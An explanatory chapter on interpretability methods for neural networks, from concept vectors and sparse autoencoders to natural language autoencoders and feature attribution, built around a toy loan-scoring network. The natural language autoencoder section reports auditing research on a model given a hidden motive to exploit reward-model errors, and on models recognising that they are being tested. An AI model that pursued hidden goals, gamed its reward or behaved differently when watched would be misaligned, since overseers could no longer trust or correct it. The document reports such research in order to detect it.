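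In the loan network, the label a unit receives depends on which concepts are on the list. Among the nine applicants whose income and savings are each 0, 1 or 2, h₂ is active for three: (1, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 2). The concept "income of 2" covers three applicants, two of whom activate h₂, so it scores 2/4, or 0.5. The concept "has both income and savings" covers four, including all three who activate h₂, and scores 0.75. If the list contained only these two concepts, the developer would label h₂ a detector of people with both income and savings. The correct description, "total above 2", would score 1, but the developer would have to include it in the list to find it.

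### Concept directions

In 2018 Been Kim and colleagues proposed *TCAV* (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which doesn't require any one neuron to match the concept. Samek and Müller classify both TCAV and dissection as meta-explanations. The user chooses a concept and supplies examples of it, such as pictures of striped things, and a set of random pictures. TCAV runs both sets through the network and records the activations at one layer. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets of activations. The concept's vector, v, is the direction that leads most directly from the random side to the striped side.

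The next step is to see whether moving in that direction would raise the score for a class, such as "zebra":

S(x) = ∇g(a(x)) · v

Here a(x) holds the layer's activations for the picture x, and g is the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the zebra score. The gradient ∇g shows how the score responds to each activation. If S(x) is positive, a small step towards "striped" raises the score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which this happens:

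TCAV = (number of zebra pictures with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra pictures)

Even a meaningless direction produces some score, so the researchers repeated the procedure with many sets of random pictures and kept only results that differed reliably from chance.

Using TCAV, Kim and colleagues found that stripes mattered for recognizing zebras, and red for recognizing fire engines. In a more demanding test, they added captions, some of them wrong, to photographs and trained networks that relied on the captions to different degrees. TCAV's scores agreed with how much each network used the caption. People who looked at heatmaps of the same networks correctly judged whether the image or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed.

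TCAV can still mislead, as it does in the loan network when the concept is "has savings". To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses the difference between average activations as the concept's direction. The six applicants with savings have average activations of 2.5 for h₁ and 0.67 for h₂, and the three without have 1 and 0, so the direction is (1.5, 0.67). Since f = h₁ − h₂, a full step in that direction raises everyone's score by 1.5 − 0.67 = 0.83, and the TCAV score is 100%. Yet more savings would not change Ada's score. Above a total of 2, h₂ always equals h₁ − 2, so the step leads to a pair of activations that no applicant could produce.

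The score also counts only the sign of each effect, so a concept with a tiny influence on every picture scores higher than one with a large influence on half of them. It describes a class of inputs, while Concept Relevance Propagation can show what internal units contributed to a single prediction.

### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues described a neuron in an image network that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons *polysemantic*. Dissection would label this neuron with only the concept that overlapped best, and a cat label would be wrong when the neuron responded to a car. Polysemantic neurons are common, particularly in language models, so the problem is the assumption that each neuron has one meaning, not just the choice of labels.

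The leading explanation is *superposition*. A network may need to represent many more things than it has neurons. It can do so by giving each thing its own direction in the space of activations, spread over several neurons, as long as some overlap between directions is tolerable. For example, two neurons can represent three things using directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only one thing is present, the activations show which one it is. But the first neuron's value changes for all three, so no single label fits that neuron.

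The scheme breaks down when too many things are present together. The second and third directions add up to (−1, 0), which is the exact reverse of the first. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, give a condition under which a network's directions and their combinations stay distinguishable:

μ < 1 / (2K − 1)

K is the number of directions in use at once, and μ is the largest overlap between any two, from 0 for directions at right angles to 1 for identical ones. The three directions above overlap by 0.5, which is below the limit of 1 for K = 1 but above the limit of 1/3 for K = 2. Superposition therefore depends on *sparsity*, meaning that any one input may contain only a small part of what the network can represent.

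### Sparse autoencoders

If activations are sparse sums of directions, a second network may be able to recover the directions. An *autoencoder* is a network that learns to reproduce its own input after passing it through an internal code. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) has a code with many more units than the original layer has neurons, but it can use only a few of them at a time. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, give the standard form. For an activation vector x, the code z and the reconstruction x̂ are

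z = max(0, E(x − b))

x̂ = Dz + b

where E, D and b are learned weights. Training minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zⱼ|

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty that grows with the total activity in the code. Each unit has a direction, which is a column of D, and zⱼ is how much of that direction the activation contains. Designers usually fix the length of each direction at 1, because the SAE could otherwise lower the penalty by making the directions longer and the code values smaller. Newer designs replace the penalty with a firm rule, such as keeping only the K largest values and setting the others to zero, as TopK SAEs do.

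The units of SAEs and transcoders are usually called "features". A researcher or a language model labels a feature by looking at the texts or images that activate it most. A common check is whether the label predicts where else the feature will be active, but a label can pass even if it describes something that only tends to occur alongside what actually activates the feature.

The loan network's activations can be broken down in more than one way. An applicant with a total of 3, such as Ada, has activations (3, 1). One dictionary contains the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1), and another contains (1, 0) and (2, 1). The table shows how much of each direction an applicant's activations contain. The penalty is the sum of each amount multiplied by the length of its direction.

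| Total of income and savings | (h₁, h₂) | First dictionary: (1, 0) and (1, 1) | Penalty | Second dictionary: (1, 0) and (2, 1) | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 and 0 | 1.00 | 1 and 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | (2, 0) | 2 and 0 | 2.00 | 2 and 0 | 2.00 |
| 3 | (3, 1) | 2 and 1 | 3.41 | 1 and 1 | 3.24 |
| 4 | (4, 2) | 2 and 2 | 4.83 | 0 and 2 | 4.47 |

Both dictionaries reproduce every activation exactly. The first explains the network very well, because its first amount is the score and its second is the surplus above 2, which has no effect on the score. In the second dictionary, the first amount rises to 2 and then falls back to 0, which is much harder to interpret. Training would still favour the second dictionary because it has the lower penalty, so a low loss does not guarantee that the directions are the ones a person would want.

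### Stability, coverage and usefulness of SAE features

If SAE features were the network's own units of meaning, two SAEs for the same layer should find the same ones. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points learned substantially different features. Shabalin and Piotrowski found the same problem in transcoders. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, cite work that makes the disagreement look less serious, because the features that vary between runs carry little of the information needed for reconstruction and together cover much the same part of the activation space each time.

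Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They counted a feature as recovered only if its encoder and decoder weights both closely matched those of the same reference feature. These are the results for two SAE designs on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model.

| Activations used in training | Features recovered, standard design | Features recovered, BatchTopK design |
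|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28% | 2% |
| 25 million | 41% | 17% |
| 50 million | 47% | 29% |

The SAEs trained on less data reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference SAE did, so reconstruction quality was nearly useless for predicting whether features would reappear. Moderate similarity between paired features could also be misleading. In one such pair, the smaller SAE's feature responded to words about cancer and other medical topics, while its supposed counterpart responded to mathematical expressions and code.

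A separate problem is how well the units cover the network's concepts. Klotz and colleagues list three known faults. In *feature splitting*, one concept is divided among several units, so "striped belly" might become one unit for stripes and another for bellies. In *feature absorption*, a general unit fails to respond to cases that more specialised units cover, so a unit for dogs might not respond to poodles because poodles have their own unit. In *feature composition*, concepts that often occur together merge into one. A researcher who finds no unit for a concept therefore cannot conclude that the network doesn't represent it.

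To measure these faults, Klotz and colleagues matched SAE units in image models with human-labelled attributes, allowing several units per attribute. They then made pairs of images that differed in exactly one attribute and checked whether the matched units responded. Of the measures they tried, only their own reliably distinguished a trained SAE from one with random weights, which casts doubt on earlier evaluations that relied on the others. Larger dictionaries matched the labels better, but their units tended to respond less reliably when the attribute changed. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes.

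Even a complete set of features would be of little use if it lost what the model needs for its predictions. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) replaced a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and used the resulting errors to calculate an upper limit on the original model's prediction error. For three language models, this limit was lower than the error from guessing evenly among all possible tokens, which is only a minimum requirement. Later layers gave much better results than early ones in Llama-3-8B, but the layer made little difference in GPT-2 Small.

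Hu and colleagues report a considerable improvement from a design with learned thresholds for both positive and negative values. They score a dictionary on fidelity, meaning how well it reconstructs activations, and on stability, meaning how far its directions satisfy the condition on overlap. Neurons scored well on fidelity and badly on stability, while existing SAE features were more stable but lost information. The new design scored above 98% for stability and between 85% and 97% for fidelity in all eight combinations of model and dataset. Stability in this sense means that the directions within one dictionary are distinguishable, not that a second training run would find the same ones, so Paulo and Belrose's problem remains open.

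They also compared the new units with HowNet, a database in which experts have broken word meanings into basic components. A few units matched a component directly, but more often one component was spread over several units in different layers. One label per unit therefore seems too simple for SAEs as well, though less so than for neurons.

### Natural language autoencoders

An SAE's output still needs interpreting. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, a paper that Anthropic published in May, replaced the code of numbers with English text. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the language model under study, and works as follows:

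1. The original model reads some text, and the researchers record its activation vector h for one token at one layer.
2. The *verbaliser* receives h in the place where the model would normally take in a word, and writes a few short passages, z, describing it.
3. The *reconstructor* reads z, without seeing h or the original text, and produces an estimate of h.

Training makes the estimate as close as possible to the original, by minimising the average of

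‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for a reconstructor that always gives the average activation and 1 for a perfect one. The NLAs for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely. This procedure doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, and in some early runs the text turned to gibberish while reconstruction kept improving. The researchers therefore began by training both copies on summaries written by another Claude model, which had been told to list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. They also penalised the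 verbaliser for moving too far from that style. The initial training on summaries alone gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4.

The method's best-documented success concerns an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one conversation it replied in Russian. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply began, and before the prompt had mentioned vodka, the only plausible cue. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They found the same pattern in four other conversations, each with a different language. This made them suspect faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. They then found such examples in the training data.

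Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs in an auditing game. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had given a hidden motive: to exploit known errors in the system that scores its answers during training. The motive produced dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, and an AI agent had to discover the motive behind them. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, agents with an NLA succeeded between 12% and 15% of the time without access to the training data. Agents without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs did not reliably help in any version of the game. They revealed individual habits, for example through a feature for chocolate in recipes, but not the motive that connected them.

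The improvement is large, but the agents with an NLA still failed in at least 85% of attempts. The verbaliser also started as a copy of the model with the hidden motive, so its weights contained the same knowledge. Some of its success may have come from that knowledge and not from reading activations.

Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, provide better evidence on that point. They applied verbalisers to openly available models trained to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without using it. The verbalisers had been trained on the original models, so they had no information about the secret word, and the prompts contained none of the three words. At positions where the text was the same for all three versions of a model, the descriptions contained the right word 12% to 25% of the time and a wrong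 one at most 2.8% of the time, a difference that can only have come from the activations.

The descriptions also contain many invented details. In one of Anthropic's examples, a description included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" as a quotation from a text that didn't contain it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about a passage's general theme were right more often than statements about names or quotations, and that statements repeated at several nearby tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. They advise reading the descriptions for themes and checking anything important by another method.

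NLAs also take a lot of compute. Each description in the Claude versions runs to hundreds of tokens, so describing every token of a long conversation is impractical. Torrielli and colleagues found that on three of four datasets, describing 5% of positions, chosen by their place in the conversation, was nearly as good for finding a threat as describing all of them.

### Text that identifies an activation without explaining it

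An invented quotation is easy to catch by checking the original text, but an invented account of the model's reasons is harder to detect. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, October 2026) argues that the reconstruction score cannot catch it. The paper divides a description into a part that identifies the activation and a part that characterises what it does. In its example, a description says, roughly, that the state is active on words like "sorry" and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for reconstruction. If so, the second could be false or missing without changing the score.

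In the loan network, for example, Ada's activations are (3, 1). The description "her total is 3" is enough to reconstruct them perfectly, and so is "her total is 3, and her savings raised her score". The second description is false, since Ada would score 2 without her savings, but it gets the same perfect reconstruction score as the first.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence that the characterising words matter. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme, the description of its activations included the word "rabbit". The researchers changed this to "mouse", changed related words too, and ran both the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two results to the model's activations, and about half the time its rhyme changed to fit. In another test, a model was giving even numbers because its instructions said even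 numbers would be rewarded. After the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, it gave more odd numbers. Šekrst and Geld reply that this shows the activation influences the answer, but not whether it is a belief, a record of the instructions or a leaning towards certain outputs. They add that the evidence came from testing the model's behaviour, not from the reconstruction score.

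The objection is most serious where the method would be most valuable, in detecting whether a model knows it is being tested. Anthropic reports that NLA descriptions showed signs that Claude recognised a test on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The measure fell when the researchers made test prompts more realistic and rose when they pushed the activations towards awareness of being tested. Šekrst and Geld accept that something in the model tracks the difference between tests and real use. But an activation that encoded only how artificial a prompt looked would behave in the same way, and nobody can observe the model's belief directly to check which explanation is right.

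Two other studies measured how weakly the score depends on whether a description is true. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, replaced specific claims in an openly released NLA's descriptions with false ones, one at a time. The reconstruction got noticeably worse for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. This is a lower limit, because the test often missed content that was known to be there. Still, the general topic clearly affected the score far more than the details did. In small artificial models where every fact was known, Dingeto also found private codes, which are false wording that the reconstructor had learned to rely on. A separately trained reconstructor was mostly unaffected by that wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions and translating them into French, and found little sign of any, but a paraphrase that kept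 the false word would not have exposed the kind of code Dingeto found.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, used a language model to check the claims in NLA descriptions against the original text. For each of the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, the text contradicted or did not support more than 75% of the claims. One passage gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. Its description was correctly about someone's real name, but offered "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell". The descriptions were still informative, since a reader who saw only the description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

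Lek and colleagues also trained their own NLAs and found that unsupported claims and bad writing increased as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims in the Claude versions. The results come from different models and judges, but neither shows the decline in such claims that we would expect if better reconstruction meant more truthful text.

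Researchers have proposed three kinds of repair. Lek and colleagues changed the reward. Ordinary reconstruction rewards a description only for moving the best single guess closer to the activation. Suppose an activation could point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, but left and right average to zero, so the best guess is no better than before and the description earns no reward. In their version, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor receives a noisy copy of the activation along with the text and has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between "up" and "right", the word "horizontal" shows that the activation points right, so the description earns a reward. On three models, 61% to 73% of Flow-NLA's claims were unsupported or contradicted, compared with 78% to 84% for ordinary NLAs that the team trained on the same models.

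Dingeto's repair changes the model under study by adding small predictors during training. These push the model to keep chosen facts in a form that a simple classifier can read from its activations, so an auditor can check a description against the classifier's output. On a language model with 160 million parameters, the classifier could still pick out false claims after an adversary had rewritten the descriptions to include them while keeping a high reconstruction score. Without the extra training, it did no better than chance. However, developers have to choose the facts in advance, so the method is little help in detecting a motive nobody has thought of.

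Šekrst and Geld would change what people accept from the NLA, but not the NLA itself. They want reports to put identifying statements and characterising statements in separate fields, and to give the rate of invention among claims that can be checked as a minimum for those that can't. Before an audit relies on a statement about what an activation does, someone should test that statement on the model. They suggest building on the rabbit-and-mouse experiment by editing the statement and seeing whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score provides no support for the statement. If it does, the difference between the two reconstructions can be added to the model's activations to see whether the model's behaviour changes as the statement implies.

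## Explaining a prediction by changing the input, from 2010

Changing Ben's application and watching the score is a direct way to find out how much his income counted in his case, which even a perfect description of what h₁ and h₂ encode would not show. Methods that do this differ in how large a change they make and in what they substitute for a removed feature, and these choices can alter the explanation a great deal.

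### What a small change would do

*Sensitivity analysis* explains a prediction by its gradient. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, which appeared in a journal in 2010, applied this idea to single decisions by any classifier. Their explanation is the vector

η(x) = ∇p(x)

where p(x) is the probability the model gives to a class. A positive entry means that a small increase in that feature would make the class more probable. If a classifier outputs only a decision, they first fit a smooth imitation of it and take the gradient of that.

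The researchers tested the method on a model that predicts whether a chemical causes mutations. They trained the model on 2,000 compounds, each described by counts of 142 molecular fragments, and computed gradients for another 4,512. When they ranked the fragments by average gradient, nine of the ten that chemists knew to be harmful came near the top. The five known to counteract the harm had an average rank of 138. The individual gradients also showed an exception that the averages hid. Fragments called epoxides usually push the prediction towards "causes mutations", but in steroids their gradients were just below zero. Chemists already knew that epoxides don't have this harmful effect in steroids, but the researchers had not given the model that information.

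For Ada, with income 2 and savings 1, both gradients are 0, which is correct but doesn't explain her score of 2. Baehrens and colleagues recognised this problem. At the top of a peak, second derivatives can still show which features matter. On a flat stretch like Ada's, the second derivatives are also zero, and the best the researchers could suggest was to smooth the imitation classifier more heavily so that its gradients reflect the slope further away.

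*SmoothGrad* does something similar by averaging the gradient over n randomly altered copies of the input:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σ ∇f(x + noise)

People usually use it to smooth the gradients of deep networks, which can change sharply between almost identical inputs. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in each feature, about 8% of Ada's copies land on the slope, and both her features get 0.08. More noise would give higher values. These values reflect how close Ada is to the slope, so they still don't divide her score between her features.

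### Removing one feature at a time

*Occlusion* makes a bigger change by removing a whole feature:

Oᵢ = f(x) − f(x with feature i removed)

Most models can't run with a feature missing, so a feature is "removed" by replacing it with a reference value. Together, the reference values form the *baseline*, here an applicant with no income and no savings, (0, 0). Ada's score is 2. It would fall to 1 without her income and stay at 2 without her savings, so occlusion assigns 1 to her income and 0 to her savings.

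Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the network's output at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made the probability of "Pomeranian" drop sharply, and the network's top prediction became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the most active group of neurons in one layer responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the classification depended most on the wheel. A group of neurons can therefore respond strongly to something that has little effect on the output.

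Occlusion understates the effect of features that can substitute for each other. Ada's two occlusion scores add up to 1, although removing both features would lower the model's output by 2. Her savings get a score of 0 because her income is enough without them. An applicant with income 2 and savings 2 would get 0 for both features, since either is enough alone.

*Meaningful perturbation* can delete several parts of the input together, and can delete a part only partly. It searches for the smallest deletion that makes the score low. If the search could delete the equivalent of one whole feature from Ada's application, it would delete all her income, because dividing the deletion among her features in any other way would leave her score above 1. Samek and Müller note that such searches can take a lot of computation.

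### Shapley values and SHAP

*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. To explain a prediction, the method starts from the baseline, adds the features one at a time and records how much each one raises the score. It then averages each feature's effect over every possible order. Ada's example has two features, so there are only two orders.

| Order | Added by income | Added by savings |
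|---|---|---|
| Income first | 2 − 0 = 2 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| Savings first | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Average | 1.5 | 0.5 |

For M features, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. |S| is the number of features in the set, and v(S) is the score when only those features are present. The first bracket is the fraction of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

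*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed using Shapley values under the name SHAP. It showed that LIME and several other methods explain a prediction as a sum of one term per feature, and that only Shapley values meet three conditions for such a sum. The terms and the starting value must add up to the prediction. A missing feature must get 0. If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, the feature's value must not fall. The proof assumes a definition of "missing", so it doesn't show which baseline to choose.

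An exact calculation needs the score for every combination of features, which means more than a million combinations for 20 features. Lundberg and Lee's *Kernel SHAP* estimates the values from a sample. Like LIME, it fits a linear model to the scores of altered copies, but it gives each combination the weight

π(S) = (M − 1) / [C(M, |S|) · |S| · (M − |S|)]

where C(M, |S|) is the number of combinations of that size. The weight is infinite when no features or all of them are present, which forces the linear model to match both of those scores exactly. Otherwise, very small and very large combinations count most. With four features, a combination of one or three gets a weight of 0.25 and a combination of two gets 0.125.

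In Ada's case, the exact matches mean that the constant is 0 and the two values add up to 2. The remaining combinations are income alone, which scores 2, and savings alone, which scores 1. They have equal weight, so the best fit minimises

(2 − φ₁)² + (1 − φ₂)², with φ₁ + φ₂ = 2

The answer is again 1.5 and 0.5. The linear model is wrong by 0.5 for each feature alone but, unlike the earlier LIME-style fit, is exactly right for Ada.

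### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, kept the gradient but measured it along the whole way from the baseline to the input. Their method, *integrated gradients*, raises all the features together in a straight line:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at Ada's input. At each α, income is 2α and savings are α, for a total of 3α. Both gradients are 1 until the total reaches 2, at α = 2/3, and 0 after that, so both integrals equal 2/3. Multiplying by her income of 2 and her savings of 1 gives 4/3 for income and 2/3 for savings.

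These values add up to 2, the difference between Ada's score and the baseline's. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property *completeness*. It is useful for checking the calculation, because a computer approximates the integral with a sum over separate steps. With 10 steps, Ada's values are 1.2 and 0.6, which total only 1.8, so 10 steps are too few. The researchers found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the right answer, though a translation model needed up to 1,000.

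They also used the method to find faults in models. In a network that predicted the activity of molecules, several atoms received identical scores despite having different neighbours, because the network's design failed to mix information about atoms and their bonds properly. A model that sorted questions by the type of answer they required had learned to treat the name "Charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

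Integrated gradients and Shapley values give different explanations for Ada, even though they use the same baseline and both add up to 2. Sundararajan and colleagues give a sharper example with a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers. For the input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives the first number all the credit, because it is the smaller one all along the path. Shapley values give each number half the credit, because raising either one alone from 0 leaves the output at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one result "seems somewhat subjective".

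Integrated gradients and Shapley values have each been proved to be the only method that meets certain conditions, but the conditions differ. Among methods based on a single path, only integrated gradients always treats interchangeable features alike. Shapley values average over many paths, so that proof doesn't rule them out. The proofs show what each method guarantees, but not which account of Ada is right.

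The results for both applicants, with (0, 0) as the baseline where one is needed, are as follows.

| Method | Ada's income | Ada's savings | Ben's income | Ben's savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.33 | 0.67 | 1 | 0 |

### Baselines and correlated features

The last three methods give Ben's savings 0 because he has none, like the baseline. Suppose the bank instead compares him with a typical applicant, who has income 1, savings 1 and a score of 2. All three methods now give his income 0 and his savings −1. Both explanations are accurate. The first explains why he scores 1 instead of 0, and the second explains why he scores 1 instead of 2. The second seems more useful in a refusal letter, but with this new baseline both of Ada's features get 0, because she scores no more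 than the typical applicant.

For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and contains no information, such as an all-black image. With that baseline, a black pixel always gets an attribution of 0, even if the model relies on its being dark, because integrated gradients multiplies by the difference between the input and the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists other common choices, including the average input, a blurred copy of the image, and random examples from the training data.

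Correlated features raise a further problem, because filling in one feature without regard to the others can produce cases that never occur. Suppose half the bank's applicants are exactly like Ada and the other half have no income and no savings. The average score is 1, so there is 1 point to divide between Ada's income and savings. There are two standard ways to fill in what is missing:

- The *marginal* method draws the missing value from all applicants. It creates people with savings but no income, who don't exist at this bank, and gives Ada's income 0.75 and her savings 0.25.
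- The *conditional* method draws only from applicants who share the features that are present. Anyone with savings of 1 also has an income of 2, so either feature reveals the whole application, and each gets 0.5.

The conditional method uses only realistic cases, but it can credit a feature that the model ignores. If the bank's score were equal to income, savings would still get 0.5, because income can be inferred from them. The marginal method would correctly give them 0. It therefore seems better for finding out what the model uses, provided that the model's behaviour on unrealistic cases isn't misleading.

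Sarpong and Commey point out that the two methods give each combination of features the same score only when the features are independent. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP conditionally, but they also offered approximations that assume independence to make the calculation easier. The name "SHAP" alone therefore doesn't show which version someone has used. Sarpong and Commey want researchers to report such choices with every attribution because no method avoids them, a point they support with impossibility results.

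### The smallest change that alters the decision

If Ben had savings of 0.5, his score would be 1.5 and the bank would approve the loan. But an attribution of 0 for savings could lead him to think that saving money won't help. The attribution is 0 because it divides up the score he already has, and his missing savings contribute nothing to that score. A *counterfactual explanation* addresses what he could do next by describing a change that would have altered the decision.

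In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed giving such explanations to people affected by automated decisions. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused a loan because the applicant's income was £30,000, and that it would have offered one at £45,000. They wanted people to receive such statements after favourable decisions as well. Ada would be told that she would lose her approval only if her income and savings fell by more than 1.5 in total.

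Finding a counterfactual is an optimisation problem:

arg min over x′ of max over λ of [λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)]

Now x′ is the altered application, y′ is the score it should reach, and d measures how far it is from the original, x. The number λ sets how much missing y′ matters. In practice, a program finds the best x′ for one value of λ, raises λ, and repeats until the score is close enough to y′. If Ben can change only his savings, and d is the size of the change, the best savings are 0.45 when λ is 10 and 0.495 when λ is 100. They approach 0.5 as λ grows.

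The search normally follows the gradient, so it would get stuck if it started from Ada. Wachter and colleagues start it from several random points instead. Different starts may also lead to different counterfactuals, which is useful because there is usually more than one. For example, Ben could gain 0.5 in income, 0.5 in savings, or any mixture that adds up to 0.5.

The distance measure decides which of these counts as closest. Wachter and colleagues suggest

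d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of feature k from its median in the data. This makes it cheap to change a feature that varies a lot between people, and it tends to produce explanations that change only a few features. If savings vary twice as much as incomes do, Ben's closest counterfactual is to save 0.5. Ordinary squared distance would instead have him gain 0.25 of each.

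Wachter and colleagues showed how much this matters with a network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. They looked for changes that would give each student an average prediction. They first treated race as a number that could take values such as 0.3. After they limited race to its two recorded values, the search produced impossible earlier grades such as −1.6 and 8.4. With the distance measure above, the search left earlier grades unchanged and mostly changed the exam score.

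For the two Black students among the five examples, the counterfactual also changed their race to white, which showed that the predictions depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't prove that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one of the ways to change the result.

A change that is small in the data may also be impossible in life. Nobody can become younger, and Ben may find it easier to save than to get a rise. The method treats features as independent, although a better job would probably raise both his income and his savings. Wachter and colleagues accept this limitation, partly because realistic causal models are hard to build and explain. They recommend offering several different counterfactuals. For images, the closest change is often noise too faint for people to see, which explains nothing to them. Wachter and colleagues conclude that a counterfactual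 must come from a possible world as well as a close one.

In *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning*, Vo, Chau and colleagues (2026) studied which explanations can lead people to harm themselves. Suppose the bank offers better terms for higher scores, each point is worth 1 to Ben, and each unit of savings takes effort he values at 0.6. From his gradient of 1, he concludes that saving 2 units would raise his score by 2, for a net gain of 0.8. But the score stops rising at 2, so he gains only 1 point and ends up 0.2 worse off. Vo and colleagues prove that a simplified model can be safe for everyone only if it never overstates the benefit of a change that would help, and LIME and SHAP don't guarantee this.

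A recommendation that states both the change and the resulting score avoids the problem, because Ben can weigh the true benefit against how hard the change would be for him. The proof assumes that he either follows the recommendation exactly or does nothing, and that the bank still uses the same model when he applies again.

### Removing parts of a prompt

With language models, the inputs that people most often want to test are the documents, search results and earlier messages in the prompt. *Context attribution* measures how much each part contributed to a response. Researchers keep the response fixed, remove part of the context, and see how much less probable the response becomes. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, write the score of a source sᵢ as

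τᵢ = log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without sᵢ)

where R is the response, Q the question and C the context. This is occlusion under another name, *leave-one-out*. A source can be a document, a paragraph, a sentence or a single token. The choice matters for cost, since the method needs one run of the model for each source and one more for the full context.

Liu and colleagues made this more than 300 times faster in some cases. They reused calculations for the text before each deletion, tested whole paragraphs before the sentences inside them, and used a small model to estimate the scores of a larger one from the same family. In question-answering examples, a paragraph's score correlated at 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores. But if paragraphs repeated each other, removing them one at a time would miss their importance, just as occlusion does for an applicant with both high income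 and high savings.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove random sets of sentences instead and fit a linear model to the results, much as LIME does. They add a penalty that sets most weights to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences, whereas leave-one-out would have needed 99. The method finds what led to a statement, which may not be what supports it. If a model misreads a passage, a search for supporting evidence may find nothing, but removing the passage will show that the error came from it.

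For longer tasks, running the model fewer times than there are sentences may not be enough. *Tokengeist* (2026) applied ContextCite with 64 runs to conversations with AI agents, which had a median of 77 sentences in one dataset. With so few runs, many sets of weights fit equally well, and the penalty determines which set is chosen. For one model, the method found 42% of the true sources at first, and 86% when the researchers repeatedly traced the sources it found back to earlier ones.

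Shapley values are practical only when the prompt has few parts. *Shapley in Context* (2026) divides the risk section of a company's annual report by its headings. There are five on average, so the exact calculation takes about 2⁵ = 32 calls to a language model. With 98 sentences, it would take 2⁹⁸ calls, a number with 30 digits. According to *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), which divides questions and images into tokens, even estimating the values accurately can take thousands of runs for one answer. *TokenShapley* (2025) also works with single tokens, and uses a similarity search over stored data to help calculate their values.

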